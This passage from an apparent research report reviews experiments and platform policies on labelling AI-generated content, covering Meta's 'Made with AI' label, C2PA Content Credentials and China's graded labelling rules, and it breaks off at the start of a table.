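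Researchers have tested what people conclude from such labels on pictures, headlines, news articles and health advice. None of these experiments showed participants a detector's percentage, and only one described its label as the result of detection. Most of the evidence therefore applies only indirectly to detector scores, although several of the experiments used text.

### What people expect labels to do

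*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) began with five online focus groups, with 18 participants in total from the EU and the United States. Most thought labels were helpful, and some expected them to help people recognise misinformation. Half said they would view labelled content more negatively. A few worried that other users would "blindly trust" unlabelled content.

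The groups also discussed whether a label should include a detector's probability. One concern was that people would find the number hard to interpret, but one group thought a percentage would make labels more informative. The participants were unusually interested in technology, and a sample of 18 is too small to show how common these views are.

### True and false claims, real and generated images

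In April 2025 the same researchers ran a survey experiment with 1,354 people, about half from the EU and half from the United States. Each participant saw 24 simulated social media posts and judged whether the claim in each was true. The posts combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images, six posts for each combination. One post paired a human-made image with the false claim that the environmental group Extinction Rebellion was responsible for rubbish in London's Hyde Park. The researchers couldn't find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of some false posts to make them true.

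A control group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI image and on nothing else. A third group saw one in three posts of each kind mislabelled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

The table shows the percentage of people who would believe each kind of claim, calculated from the published coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Those coefficients are rounded, so the percentages could be off by about a point.

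| Claim and image | No labels | Correct labels | A third of posts mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 37% | 35% |

Each row covers different posts, so figures can be compared only within a row. The researchers compared the control group with the two label groups combined. If labels had no effect, a difference as large as the one in either AI row would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments, and one as large as that for false claims with human-made images would occur in about 1 in 500. They found no clear change for true claims with human-made images.

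The first row shows the effect regulators hope for. The researchers estimate that people correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But the labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones.

Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this ability with a standard formula:

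d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts each share into a number of standard deviations, and a result of zero means the person can't tell true claims from false ones. Someone who believed 41% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones would score about 0.48. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a drop that was only just statistically significant. Labels didn't affect people's confidence.

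The net effect of labels could be better or worse on a real platform, because the experiment used equal numbers of each kind of post. With correct labels, belief fell by about four percentage points for false claims with AI images and rose by about four for false claims with human-made images. At those rates, labels would reduce total belief in false claims only if at least as many of those claims came with AI images as with human-made ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that photographs taken out of context or deceptively cropped are still a pressing problem.

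### Reading "AI" as "false"

People seem to have made two inferences. The first is that a claim with an AI label is probably false, which would explain why belief fell in both AI rows.

In this experiment the inference was a mistake, because the label was equally common on true and false claims. The participants couldn't have known that. On a real platform the inference might be a reasonable rule of thumb, depending on how often AI images there accompany false claims compared with true ones.

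Some people may also dislike AI content, or see no good reason for a real news story to have an artificial picture. Either reaction could make them believe the claim less, even if they never consider how often AI posts are false.

Another experiment suggests that people take the word "AI" as a warning even without an explicit one. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. One group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI posts. Another group saw the label "Misleading" on those posts, with a note that the media came from AI and might mislead. A control group saw no labels.

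Participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether the event in each picture had really happened. Both labels lowered the ratings by about nine points, with no detectable difference between them. Doubting the labelled posts was usually right in this study because the AI images misrepresented events, but the same reaction would be a mistake for an accurate report with a generated illustration.

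### Reading "no label" as "genuine"

The second inference is that a post without a label is trustworthy. This resembles the implied truth effect, in which labelling some items makes people trust the unlabelled ones more. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand described the effect in 2020 after testing fact-checkers' warnings on false headlines. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the warnings in the first experiment lowered belief in the flagged headlines by about 3.2 points out of 100 and raised belief in the others by about 1.1. Both changes were larger in a second experiment with larger warnings, and the rise was still about a third the size of the fall.

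A reader who takes an unflagged headline as true only has to assume that someone has fact-checked it. To take a post as true because it has no AI label, she has to infer first that it wasn't made by AI, and then that it is true because it wasn't.

The first step, inferring that an unlabelled post contains no AI images, is partly justified. Suppose that 20 of 100 posts contain AI images and the platform labels 14 of them. Six of the 86 unlabelled posts then contain AI images, or 7%, compared with 20% of all posts, so a missing label does make AI less likely. If the platform labels only six of the 20, then 14 of the 94 unlabelled posts contain AI images, or 15%, and a missing label is much weaker evidence.

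The second step fails no matter how good the labels are. The Hyde Park post, for example, would correctly have no AI label, but its caption would still be false.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that belief may have risen because labels draw people's attention to the dangers of AI and leave them less alert to ordinary misinformation. They didn't ask participants for their reasons, so the survey results can't distinguish this explanation from the implied truth effect.

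The German experiment found a similar but smaller effect on unlabelled posts. After people had seen at least one label, their ratings of unlabelled posts rose by about 1.9 points, a fifth of the direct effect. The increase was 2.4 points for authentic photographs and 1.1 for unlabelled AI images. The 1.1-point increase could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two increases.

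If the rise in trust is mainly for authentic photographs, it isn't necessarily harmful. All the authentic posts in the German study showed real events, so people who trusted them more were more accurate. The study didn't include genuine photographs with false captions, which is where the larger survey found harm.

Small increases can still add up, because most posts on a platform have no label. In the German results, one label lowered its post's rating by nine points, while each unlabelled post gained nearly two. The total gain would exceed the total loss if there were more than about five unlabelled posts for every labelled one. Participants saw only three unlabelled posts for each labelled one, and the effect on each post may shrink when labels are rarer.

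Labelling trustworthy items might counter the effect. When Pennycook and colleagues added a "Verified" label to some true headlines, the extra trust in unlabelled headlines disappeared. The equivalent for images could be a notice such as YouTube's "Captured with a camera", which relies on metadata. Someone could still misread that notice as support for an image's caption, and the Hyde Park photograph might qualify for the notice.

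### When some of the labels are wrong

People relied on labels even when many were wrong. In the group with mislabelled posts, belief in false claims with AI images was back at about 16%, the same as with no labels, although two-thirds of those images were still labelled. Either people trusted the labels less, or they were more inclined to believe false posts whose AI images had no label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues favour the second explanation, which fits the rise in belief for human-made images, but we can't tell from group averages which is right.

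Participants were poor judges of whether the labels were accurate. After the main task, the researchers told them that labels can be wrong and asked whether they had noticed any errors. In the group that had seen only correct labels, 67% said that some AI images were unlabelled, and 49% said that some human-made images were wrongly labelled as AI. The warning may have prompted some of these answers, but the figures were only slightly higher, at 72% and 53%, in the group that had seen real labelling errors.

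People can doubt a labelling system and still be influenced by its labels when they judge a post. About 58% of those who saw labels said the labels had influenced them at least a little, and 76% wanted to see such labels on real platforms. Asked which mistake was worse, 48% said both were equally bad, 34% chose unlabelled AI images, and 17% chose mislabelled human-made images. Unlike China's labels, none of the labels in the study distinguished confirmed AI content from suspected AI content.

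### Labels on headlines and articles

When people see an "AI-generated" label on text, they may overestimate how much of it a machine wrote. Altay and Gilardi tested this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024). Participants trusted labelled headlines less, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, partly because they took the label to mean that AI had produced the headlines without human help.

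Readers may assume that a post labelled as AI is "100% AI", even though the label contains no number. A label on a news story could mean that a chatbot wrote all of it or that an editor used one to shorten a paragraph. More specific wording may help. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study by Merle, Krueger and Schneider in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than ones described as "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced".

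The loss of trust may not spread far beyond the labelled article. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 British adults drawn from a random sample of addresses, so the results represent the public better than those of most online experiments. Everyone read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like the BBC's news site. For about half, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it.

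The notice lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in learning more about the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation.

The label reduced perceived accuracy less among participants who had first read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the label more damaging. Part of the distrust may therefore come from unfamiliarity. More than half of the people asked said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure, so the label might have a different effect now.

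*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether labelling a message as AI-written makes it less convincing. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, in July 2024. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and gave a third no information about the author.

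The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.7 to +2.0. The label therefore probably removed no more than about a sixth of the persuasive effect. It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

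Of the participants who saw the AI label, 95% accepted it, so they hadn't simply overlooked or disbelieved it. The supposed author mattered more to older people, who were persuaded about three points less when the message was labelled as written by AI rather than by a human.

### A label that made false posts more credible

A study of health and food advice in China found that a label can increase trust in false content. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people to rate the credibility of eight posts in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight posts, of which four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

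On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised those of misleading posts by about 0.7. Without the notice, people rated accurate posts 0.8 points higher than misleading ones. With it, they could no longer tell the two apart and rated misleading posts 0.1 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Lin and Zhang think many readers regard machines as objective, which helps false posts that sound factual. They also suggest that readers see AI as competent but cold, and that the label makes a post seem less like the work of a human expert. Both would hurt accurate posts that depend on a good explanation. Positive attitudes to AI in China may strengthen the belief that machines are objective. On the food posts, even people with relatively negative views of AI found labelled misinformation 0.7 points more credible,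 compared with 1.4 points for those with the most favourable views.

Another possible explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement, which would move their ratings of both kinds of post towards the middle of the scale. The wording may also matter, because some people could take "detected" to mean that a system had checked the content. The study tested neither idea. It used only eight posts, and the researchers had chosen misleading ones that people found unconvincing in a pretest, so the ratings of those posts had plenty of room to rise. The result needs repeating before anyone assumes that detection notices generally make false posts more believable.

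### An "AI label" about truth

The name "AI label" can cause confusion. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, ran a trial in which 6,000 adults judged 15 posts (*Helping Users to Assess Content Online*, 2026). The trial's "AI label" meant that AI had flagged the information as fake. It didn't indicate whether AI had made the post.

In this trial the label appeared on all five false posts and none of the ten true ones, so people would have been right to treat it as proof of falsehood. Ofcom found no loss of trust in the true posts. Because every false post was labelled, the trial couldn't show whether labels make people believe unlabelled falsehoods.

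People still didn't make full use of the labels. A short quiz on spotting false content, which participants took before seeing the posts, generally improved their accuracy more than the labels did, even though the labels identified exactly which posts were false. People similarly relied too little on deepfake detectors.

### Why the trials disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A photograph is evidence that something happened, so learning that AI generated it removes that evidence. Learning that AI wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't make the argument any better or worse. This difference could explain why labels clearly lowered belief in pictured events but hardly affected support for policies.

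It doesn't explain why the British readers rated a labelled article as less accurate while the Americans showed no significant change. The American study had about 500 people in each label group, against about 1,900 in the British one, so it could more easily have missed a small effect. The American study also described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured people.

A label's effect also depends on the topic. In the Chinese study, among people with average attitudes to AI, the notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts about food by 0.3 points and of those about heart health and eye disease by 0.1. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, so their result may not apply to more divisive subjects.

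The side effects a trial can detect depend on its mix of true and false items. The British and American text studies didn't compare true content with false content, so they couldn't show whether labels make people better or worse at telling them apart. To find an effect on unlabelled posts, researchers also have to show labelled and unlabelled posts to the same people. Results from such trials vary, and Altay and Gilardi found no effect on unlabelled headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that misinformation in pictures may work differently from misinformation in text.

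A label's prominence probably matters too. The British notice came after the article, when readers had already formed an impression, while the Chinese one appeared in red above the text and had much larger effects. The studies differed in too many other ways to attribute the larger effects to placement alone. But the larger warnings in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment increased both distrust of flagged headlines and trust in unflagged ones, so making AI labels more prominent on a platform may strengthen the side effect along with the intended effect.

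## Meta's "Made with AI" label: a record of editing read as a charge of fakery

In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labeling posts "Made with AI". Some of the labels appeared on real photos that their creators had only lightly retouched. The labels were accurate in a narrow sense, because the image files contained a record of editing with an AI tool. But viewers could easily think the whole picture was fake, and many photographers protested.

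Researchers have studied such labels, and the records behind them, using pictures and videos, so applying their results to text is an extrapolation. Still, a writer who gets an "AI-assisted" result after asking a chatbot to fix her commas is in much the same position as those photographers.

### A rule about deception becomes a rule about tools

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* traces the label back to a video posted on Facebook in May 2023. The clip looped a moment from real footage of President Biden and his granddaughter to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left it up, and the case reached the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. The Board agreed that the clip didn't break Meta's rule on manipulated media, because nobody had used AI to alter it. In February 2024 the Board recommended that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead, instead of removing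 it.

Meta applied its new label when it detected industry-standard signals of AI use in a file, or when the person uploading the content declared that AI had made it. Neither condition depends on whether a post could mislead anyone. The Biden clip that led to the label would not have received it automatically, because the clip would have had no AI signals to detect.

Photographers could get the label without declaring anything. In 2024, according to an Instagram help page, people had to label realistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images. Instagram would still label an image if its systems detected signs of AI. Tech Policy Press's *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* describes photographers who had used Photoshop's generative fill for minor edits, such as expanding a background, and saw the label as a punishment.

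In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info" but kept the same criteria. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) objected that a retouched photograph still got the same label as a fully generated image. That September, Meta moved the label into the post's menu when AI tools had only edited the content, but kept it in view on fully generated content.

"AI info" no longer suggested that a machine had made the whole picture, but it told viewers almost nothing unless they opened it, and few did. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than 1 trillion displays of the label on Instagram and more than 60 million times when someone clicked on it or took some other action, or about one action for every 17,000 displays. The rate was about one in 15,000 on Facebook and one in 300 on Threads. These figures show that an explanation behind a click reaches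 very few of the people who see the label. They don't measure misunderstanding, because many people were probably scrolling past and some may already have known what the label meant.

### The rules of December 2026

Meta has since put more of the responsibility on creators. Earlier in 2026 it tested an optional "AI creator" label for accounts that often post AI content. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* said Meta could have made the label compulsory.

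On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that creators on Facebook and Instagram must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. When its systems detect an unlabeled item, Meta tells the creator and limits the item's reach, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. The creator can then declare the AI use or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer appear in recommendations to new people.

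Meta now calls the label "AI content". The main addition to Meta's labeling rule is photorealistic still images, as EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) explains. An older Meta help page gave an image of a person riding a bull as an example of something that needed no label. The rule exempts obviously unreal content and minimally edited images, so it gives photographers much of what they wanted in 2024.

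But a mistake can now reduce a photographer's audience. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram acknowledges its systems "may not always get this right". A photographer whose genuine picture loses reach can get it back either by waiting for a review or by declaring that the picture is AI-generated. If the false declaration is quicker, some people will probably make it, and viewers will then see an "AI content" label on a real photograph, apparently with the photographer's agreement.

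The exemption for small edits also makes detection difficult for any system that can't rely on metadata. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested an open image detector on two sets of 200 images. It caught 73% of fully generated images and 35% of partly edited ones, with false positive rates of 3% and 6%. At the rates for fully generated images, more than a quarter of the detector's flags would be wrong if one in ten of the images it checked were AI-generated. Meta's systems may be much better, but no one can tell how many of their flags were right unless the company publishes its error rates.

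### What a Content Credential records

The most detailed industry record of how someone made or edited a file is called a Content Credential. It follows a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A credential is built up in five steps:

1. A camera or editing program writes a list of facts about the file, called a manifest. It can include the date, the edits and the source images.
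2. The program calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture, and adds it to the manifest.
3. The program signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a signer, such as a software company or a news organisation.
4. If someone edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program adds a new manifest and links it to the old one.
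5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures.

If the checks succeed, the viewer knows that the holder of the key signed this record and that nobody has changed the picture or the record since. The record could still contain false statements, and a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene or of a fake image on a screen.

She also can't conclude anything about the caption. One real photograph seems to show a meteor falling into a volcano, but the meteor probably fell about 10 kilometres away and only appeared to hit it because of the camera's angle. An unedited copy could carry a perfect credential and still have a caption falsely claiming that a meteor had struck the volcano.

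### How the record gets lost

The credential is also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the old metadata. Editing the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard leaves the edit history incomplete. Platforms often remove the data when people upload files.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether four platforms label AI-generated images and videos. For the test, on 21 September 2026, they used ten AI tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signs of AI. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17 files, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of the 8 it could accept. TikTok lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods, but it did not label either file from OpenAI, whose tools embed that metadata.

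When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone. The main exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. Someone who saves one of these pictures and posts it elsewhere may therefore share a file with no C2PA record, even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

People who want to deceive have a reason to remove the record, so a viewer who treats the label as a sign of deception may suspect the wrong pictures. Suppose people use AI tools on 1,000 pictures, of which 900 are honest photographs with small edits and 100 are deceptive fakes. If the record survives in 80% of the honest photographs and 20% of the fakes, the platform labels 720 honest photographs and 20 fakes. Fewer than 3% of the labelled pictures are then deceptive, compared with 31% of the unlabelled ones.

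The real proportions are unknown, but the labels miss many of the pictures that matter most. In August 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for posts on subjects such as war and floods. Expert annotators identified 43 realistic fakes among 400 of these posts, and only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. As with other labels, people may wrongly take a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine.

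Even when Instagram applies a label, viewers may not see it. In a larger set of posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, while the rest appeared only in the post's description. Five of the 500 posts they examined by hand had an AI label even though the experts found no clear sign of AI. These could have been convincing fakes, real pictures with tiny edits or labelling errors, and an ordinary viewer could not tell which.

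### What people make of a provenance record

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested whether viewers judge pictures better when they can see the full provenance record. The study had 595 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The research team included two employees of Adobe, which makes Photoshop, and one from the BBC.

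Each participant saw nine pictures and videos in an imitation of a Twitter feed. Five came with a true claim about what they showed, and four with a false one. Participants rated their trust in each item and their agreement with the claim on a five-point scale. They then saw the same posts with an icon that opened a C2PA record, and rated them again.

The records helped most with two composites made by combining images or videos to deceive people. Once participants could see the original parts, their trust fell by about 0.7 points and their belief in the false claims by 0.8 to 0.9.

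About half the participants saw a normal record on every post. The others saw a mix of normal, incomplete and invalid records. An incomplete record meant someone had made an edit without updating the chain, which can happen innocently. An invalid record meant someone had tampered with it. Feng and colleagues didn't explain these terms to participants, because platforms often introduce new labels without a tutorial.

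| Record on the post | Honest media: trust | Honest media: belief in the claim | Misleading media: trust | Misleading media: belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, as on every other post | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a feed with all three kinds | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

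The two small increases in the first row could be due to chance. The rows also cover different posts, so differences between them may partly reflect the posts' content. A fairer comparison uses news pictures that some participants saw with a normal record and others with a faulty one. An incomplete record lowered trust in one honest news picture by a further 0.5 points. An invalid record lowered trust in another by 1.1 points and belief in its accurate claim by 1.2.

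An invalid record justifies some extra suspicion, since someone has interfered with the file. An incomplete record gives much less reason for doubt, because an honest photographer may have used older software. Feng and colleagues conclude that participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture.

People also trusted posts with a normal record slightly more, by 0.08 points, when the feed contained faulty records than when every record was normal. This small effect resembles the extra trust that people give to unlabelled posts after seeing labelled ones.

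Participants rated the icon and panel 4.1 out of 5 for clarity, but some of their comments suggested confusion. One wasn't sure whether "invalid" meant that the picture had failed a check or that the check hadn't worked. Another thought the name "Adobe" in a record probably meant that someone had manipulated the image. Photographers have to worry about the same inference, because a program's name can appear in the record of a harmless edit.

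The experiment was easier for participants than Instagram is for its users, because participants learned where to click before they saw the records. It also had no group that rated the feed twice without any records, so some of the changes between the two rounds may come from rating the feed a second time. The comparison between versions of the same news picture doesn't have that problem.

### Asking creators to describe their own edits

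In a 2026 study with 15 creators and 15 viewers, LeeYouk built a social media feed that replaced the short label with a much longer account of how AI had contributed to a picture. Creators could name the AI technique, explain its purpose, attach source images and mark the areas that AI had changed. The pictures were about a conflict between the United States and Iran. The study shows what could happen if platforms asked creators for more detail, though it didn't test C2PA records.

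The creators described the same picture in very different ways. Given a fully generated image of an airstrike, nine called the technique "scene simulation", two "scene extension", two "visual enhancement", one "public-figure simulation" and one "audio cleanup". Only six marked nearly the whole picture as AI-generated, while three marked part of it and six marked nothing. For an AI-enhanced photograph of a gravesite, they used seven descriptions. A platform can't get consistent labels from creators' declarations if they classify identical edits so differently.

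Viewers distinguished between an honest creator and a believable image. In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the picture. That is a sensible response to someone who openly says that a picture of an airstrike is artificial. Most viewers reported that the information helped them decide how much to trust an image. The study had only 15 viewers and used different images in each category, so it can't show whether their judgments became more accurate.

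The stated reason for using AI may matter as much as the technique. LeeYouk cites research by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to a generated news image when told it protected someone's privacy than when told it saved money, though the images could have involved the same amount of AI.

### Words for AI and words for deception

People already associate different things with the terms that platforms might use. According to MIT Sloan, a 2023 study by Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand found that people connected "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI was involved. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) adds that participants thought content with either of these terms was intentionally misleading.

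"AI generated" worked poorly as a term for misleading content. If Meta only wanted to tell people which tool a creator had used, a label containing "AI" was a reasonable choice, and certainly better than "manipulated". But a viewer can know what "AI" means and still think an AI picture is probably false.

In focus groups described in *AI-Generated or AI-Modified?* (2025), some of the 14 participants assumed that posts with AI labels were fake. Others saw the posts as trendy or took them for advertisements. Participants also preferred labels added by users to labels added by the platform. The group was small, but its responses show that viewers can interpret the same label in very different ways.

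### Labels about process and labels about harm

The policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content* distinguishes two goals of labeling. One is to tell viewers how someone created or edited the content. The other is to make the content less likely to mislead them, whether or not AI was involved. Meta's "Made with AI" label served the first goal, but its Oversight Board was mainly concerned with the second.

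*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw it without a label, and others saw it with one of several labels. Participants first rated how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its claims.

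In the first experiment, the labels lowered belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile of the group without labels. "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and "manipulated" by 0.27, a statistically significant difference. "False" lowered it by 0.23, which was not significantly different from "AI-generated".

The second experiment separated the two kinds of information. Some labels said that someone had edited or digitally altered the image, some that it came from AI, and some that it could mislead people. Others combined a statement about process with the warning. On average, adding the AI statement lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations, the editing statement by 0.12 and the warning by 0.14. The label with both the AI statement and the warning lowered belief by 0.34 compared with no label. Combining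 them had no effect beyond what each contributed.

The statement about editing lowered ratings of the image's own credibility by 0.24, about as much as the statement about AI, which lowered them by 0.23. So if Meta had replaced "Made with AI" with "Digitally altered" in 2024, photographers might have had the same trouble. Every image in this study was misleading, so participants were right to be suspicious, and the experiments can't show how much the labels would hurt honest pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues did include true claims with AI images, and their labels lowered belief in those claims too.

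The labels had smaller effects on what people said they would do. In both experiments, people were slightly less likely to say they would share or like a labelled post. But labels that only mentioned AI generally made little difference to engagement. A platform that wants to stop people from sharing misleading pictures would therefore need more than an AI label, while one that only wants to inform viewers might see the small effect as a success. (Wittenberg took a job at Meta after the research.)

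### Ten designs and three levels of detail

Could a better label design prevent this misunderstanding? *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten designs on 911 people. The designs varied in sentiment, colour and icon, position, and level of detail. A control group saw no label.

The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, and how much people trusted a label depended on its design. The labels did not significantly change people's willingness to like, comment on or share the posts. However, each of the 11 groups had only about 83 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between designs. It also mainly measured whether people believed AI had been involved. Photographers in 2024 had a different problem, because viewers could correctly believe that and still draw the wrong conclusion about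 the picture.

More detail seems to make labels clearer. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 people, nearly all undergraduates, AI images with three kinds of label. The basic label said that someone had created the image with generative AI tools. The moderate label also described the image and named the model. The longest added that AI images are often made for art or entertainment and may not accurately represent real events.

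On five-point scales, participants rated the longest label 1.1 points more informative than the basic one, 0.7 points clearer and 0.5 points more trustworthy. But the extra detail didn't change how believable or manipulated they thought the images were, or whether they would share them. The longest label made a general remark about AI images that applied equally to a cat in space and a street protest, so it gave people little help in judging either.

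When Chen and colleagues asked people what they wanted from labels, 40% mentioned technical details such as the model. Another 24% wanted to know whether AI had made all or only part of the image, and 15% wanted to know the intent behind it, such as satire or education. The labels in the experiment included neither of those last two details. All the labelled images were fully generated, so nobody in the study judged a real photograph with a small AI edit, the kind of picture that had caused the trouble on Instagram.

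### Amount, purpose and deception

The table shows why two or three words can't replace a fuller explanation. All the examples except the meteor photograph are hypothetical. The last column assumes that the file still contains its metadata and that Meta applies its original 2024 rule.

| Picture | Amount of AI | Purpose | Misleading? | "Made with AI" label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News photograph with a speck of dust removed | tiny | tidying up | no | yes |
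| News photograph with a weapon removed from someone's hand | small | changing the story | yes | yes |
| Generated picture beside an accurate science article | all of it | illustration | no | yes |
| Generated photograph of an explosion that never happened | all of it | deception | yes | yes |
| Real meteor photograph with a false caption | none | attracting attention | yes | no |

Meta's exemption for minimal edits would remove the label from the first picture. But if Meta measured an edit only by its size, the second might escape the label too. Feng and colleagues give a real example of a small edit that had a large effect and didn't need AI. Someone cropped a photograph of France's World Cup team so that Black players seemed to be standing only in the second row, when the original also showed Black players in the front row.

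Each column also requires different evidence. Editing software can record how much of a picture AI changed, though the record may not survive. Only the creator can explain the purpose, and viewers may have to take the explanation on trust. To find out whether the picture misleads, someone has to compare what it seems to show with what happened.

A notice could keep these matters apart. For a photograph with an extended background, for example, it might read:

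> Photograph. The photographer used AI to extend the sky at the top. We have not checked the caption.

This wording avoids suggesting that AI made the whole picture and warns viewers not to treat the notice as a fact-check. It would need testing, particularly on photographs that aren't misleading, because viewers might still distrust anything with "AI" in the notice. It also takes up more space than "AI info", but if Instagram put the last two sentences behind a click, hardly anyone would read them.

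## China's graded labels: certain, possible and suspected

Since 1 September 2025, online platforms in China have had to choose among three notices for posts that are or may be AI-generated. The notice tells viewers that the post is AI-generated, that it might be, or that the platform suspects it is. The platform picks the grade by the kind of evidence it has. Nobody measures how likely a post with a given grade is to be AI-made, although the grades seem to show how sure the platform is, which a plain "AI-generated" label does not.

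The research on how people read such wording used short videos and climate reports, so its application to text detectors is an extrapolation.

### Three checks in order

The rules are in the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A platform makes up to three checks on a post:

1. It looks for a hidden label in the file's metadata. AI services must add one to every file they generate, including their name or code and a reference number. If this label makes clear that the content is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so.
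2. If it finds no hidden label but the user has declared that the content is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it might be.
3. If there is no declaration either, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

The platform then writes the grade into the file. Under the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the code is 1 for AI-generated content, 2 for possibly AI-generated content and 3 for suspected AI-generated content. Other fields hold the names of the AI service and the platform, and their reference numbers for the item. No field records a probability, the kind of trace the platform found or how much of the content AI made.

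The hidden label's code for certain, possible or suspected matters when someone downloads a post and uploads it to another platform. If the second platform checks only whether a label exists, it will treat a post that the first platform merely suspected was AI-generated as certainly AI-generated.

The third check can be less strict on some platforms than on others. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates a February 2026 article by Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Yu explains that the rules don't oblige platforms to detect AI content, because many lack the technical ability. An undeclared video with no metadata could therefore get a "suspected" notice on one platform and nothing on another.

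Text is especially likely to be labeled "possible" or "suspected". When someone copies a chatbot's answer into a post as plain text, the file metadata isn't copied with it, so the platform has to rely on the user's declaration or on traces in the writing.

### Why the grades aren't a scale of probability

The strength of the evidence behind the three grades doesn't always follow their apparent order from certain to doubtful. People seldom have a reason to say they used AI when they didn't, so a declaration is usually strong evidence. Yet a post whose creator says AI made it gets the oddly weak label "might be AI-generated."

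"Suspected" covers an even wider range of evidence. It applies to a video with no metadata and no declaration, whether the video carries an AI company's visible mark, which is nearly conclusive, or merely resembles AI footage to a detector. Even the top grade can be wrong, since someone could forge a hidden label, although the Measures forbid it.

A platform could avoid the problem by naming the evidence. The last column of the table gives possible wordings, which would need testing.

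| Grade | Evidence | Code | A notice that names the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
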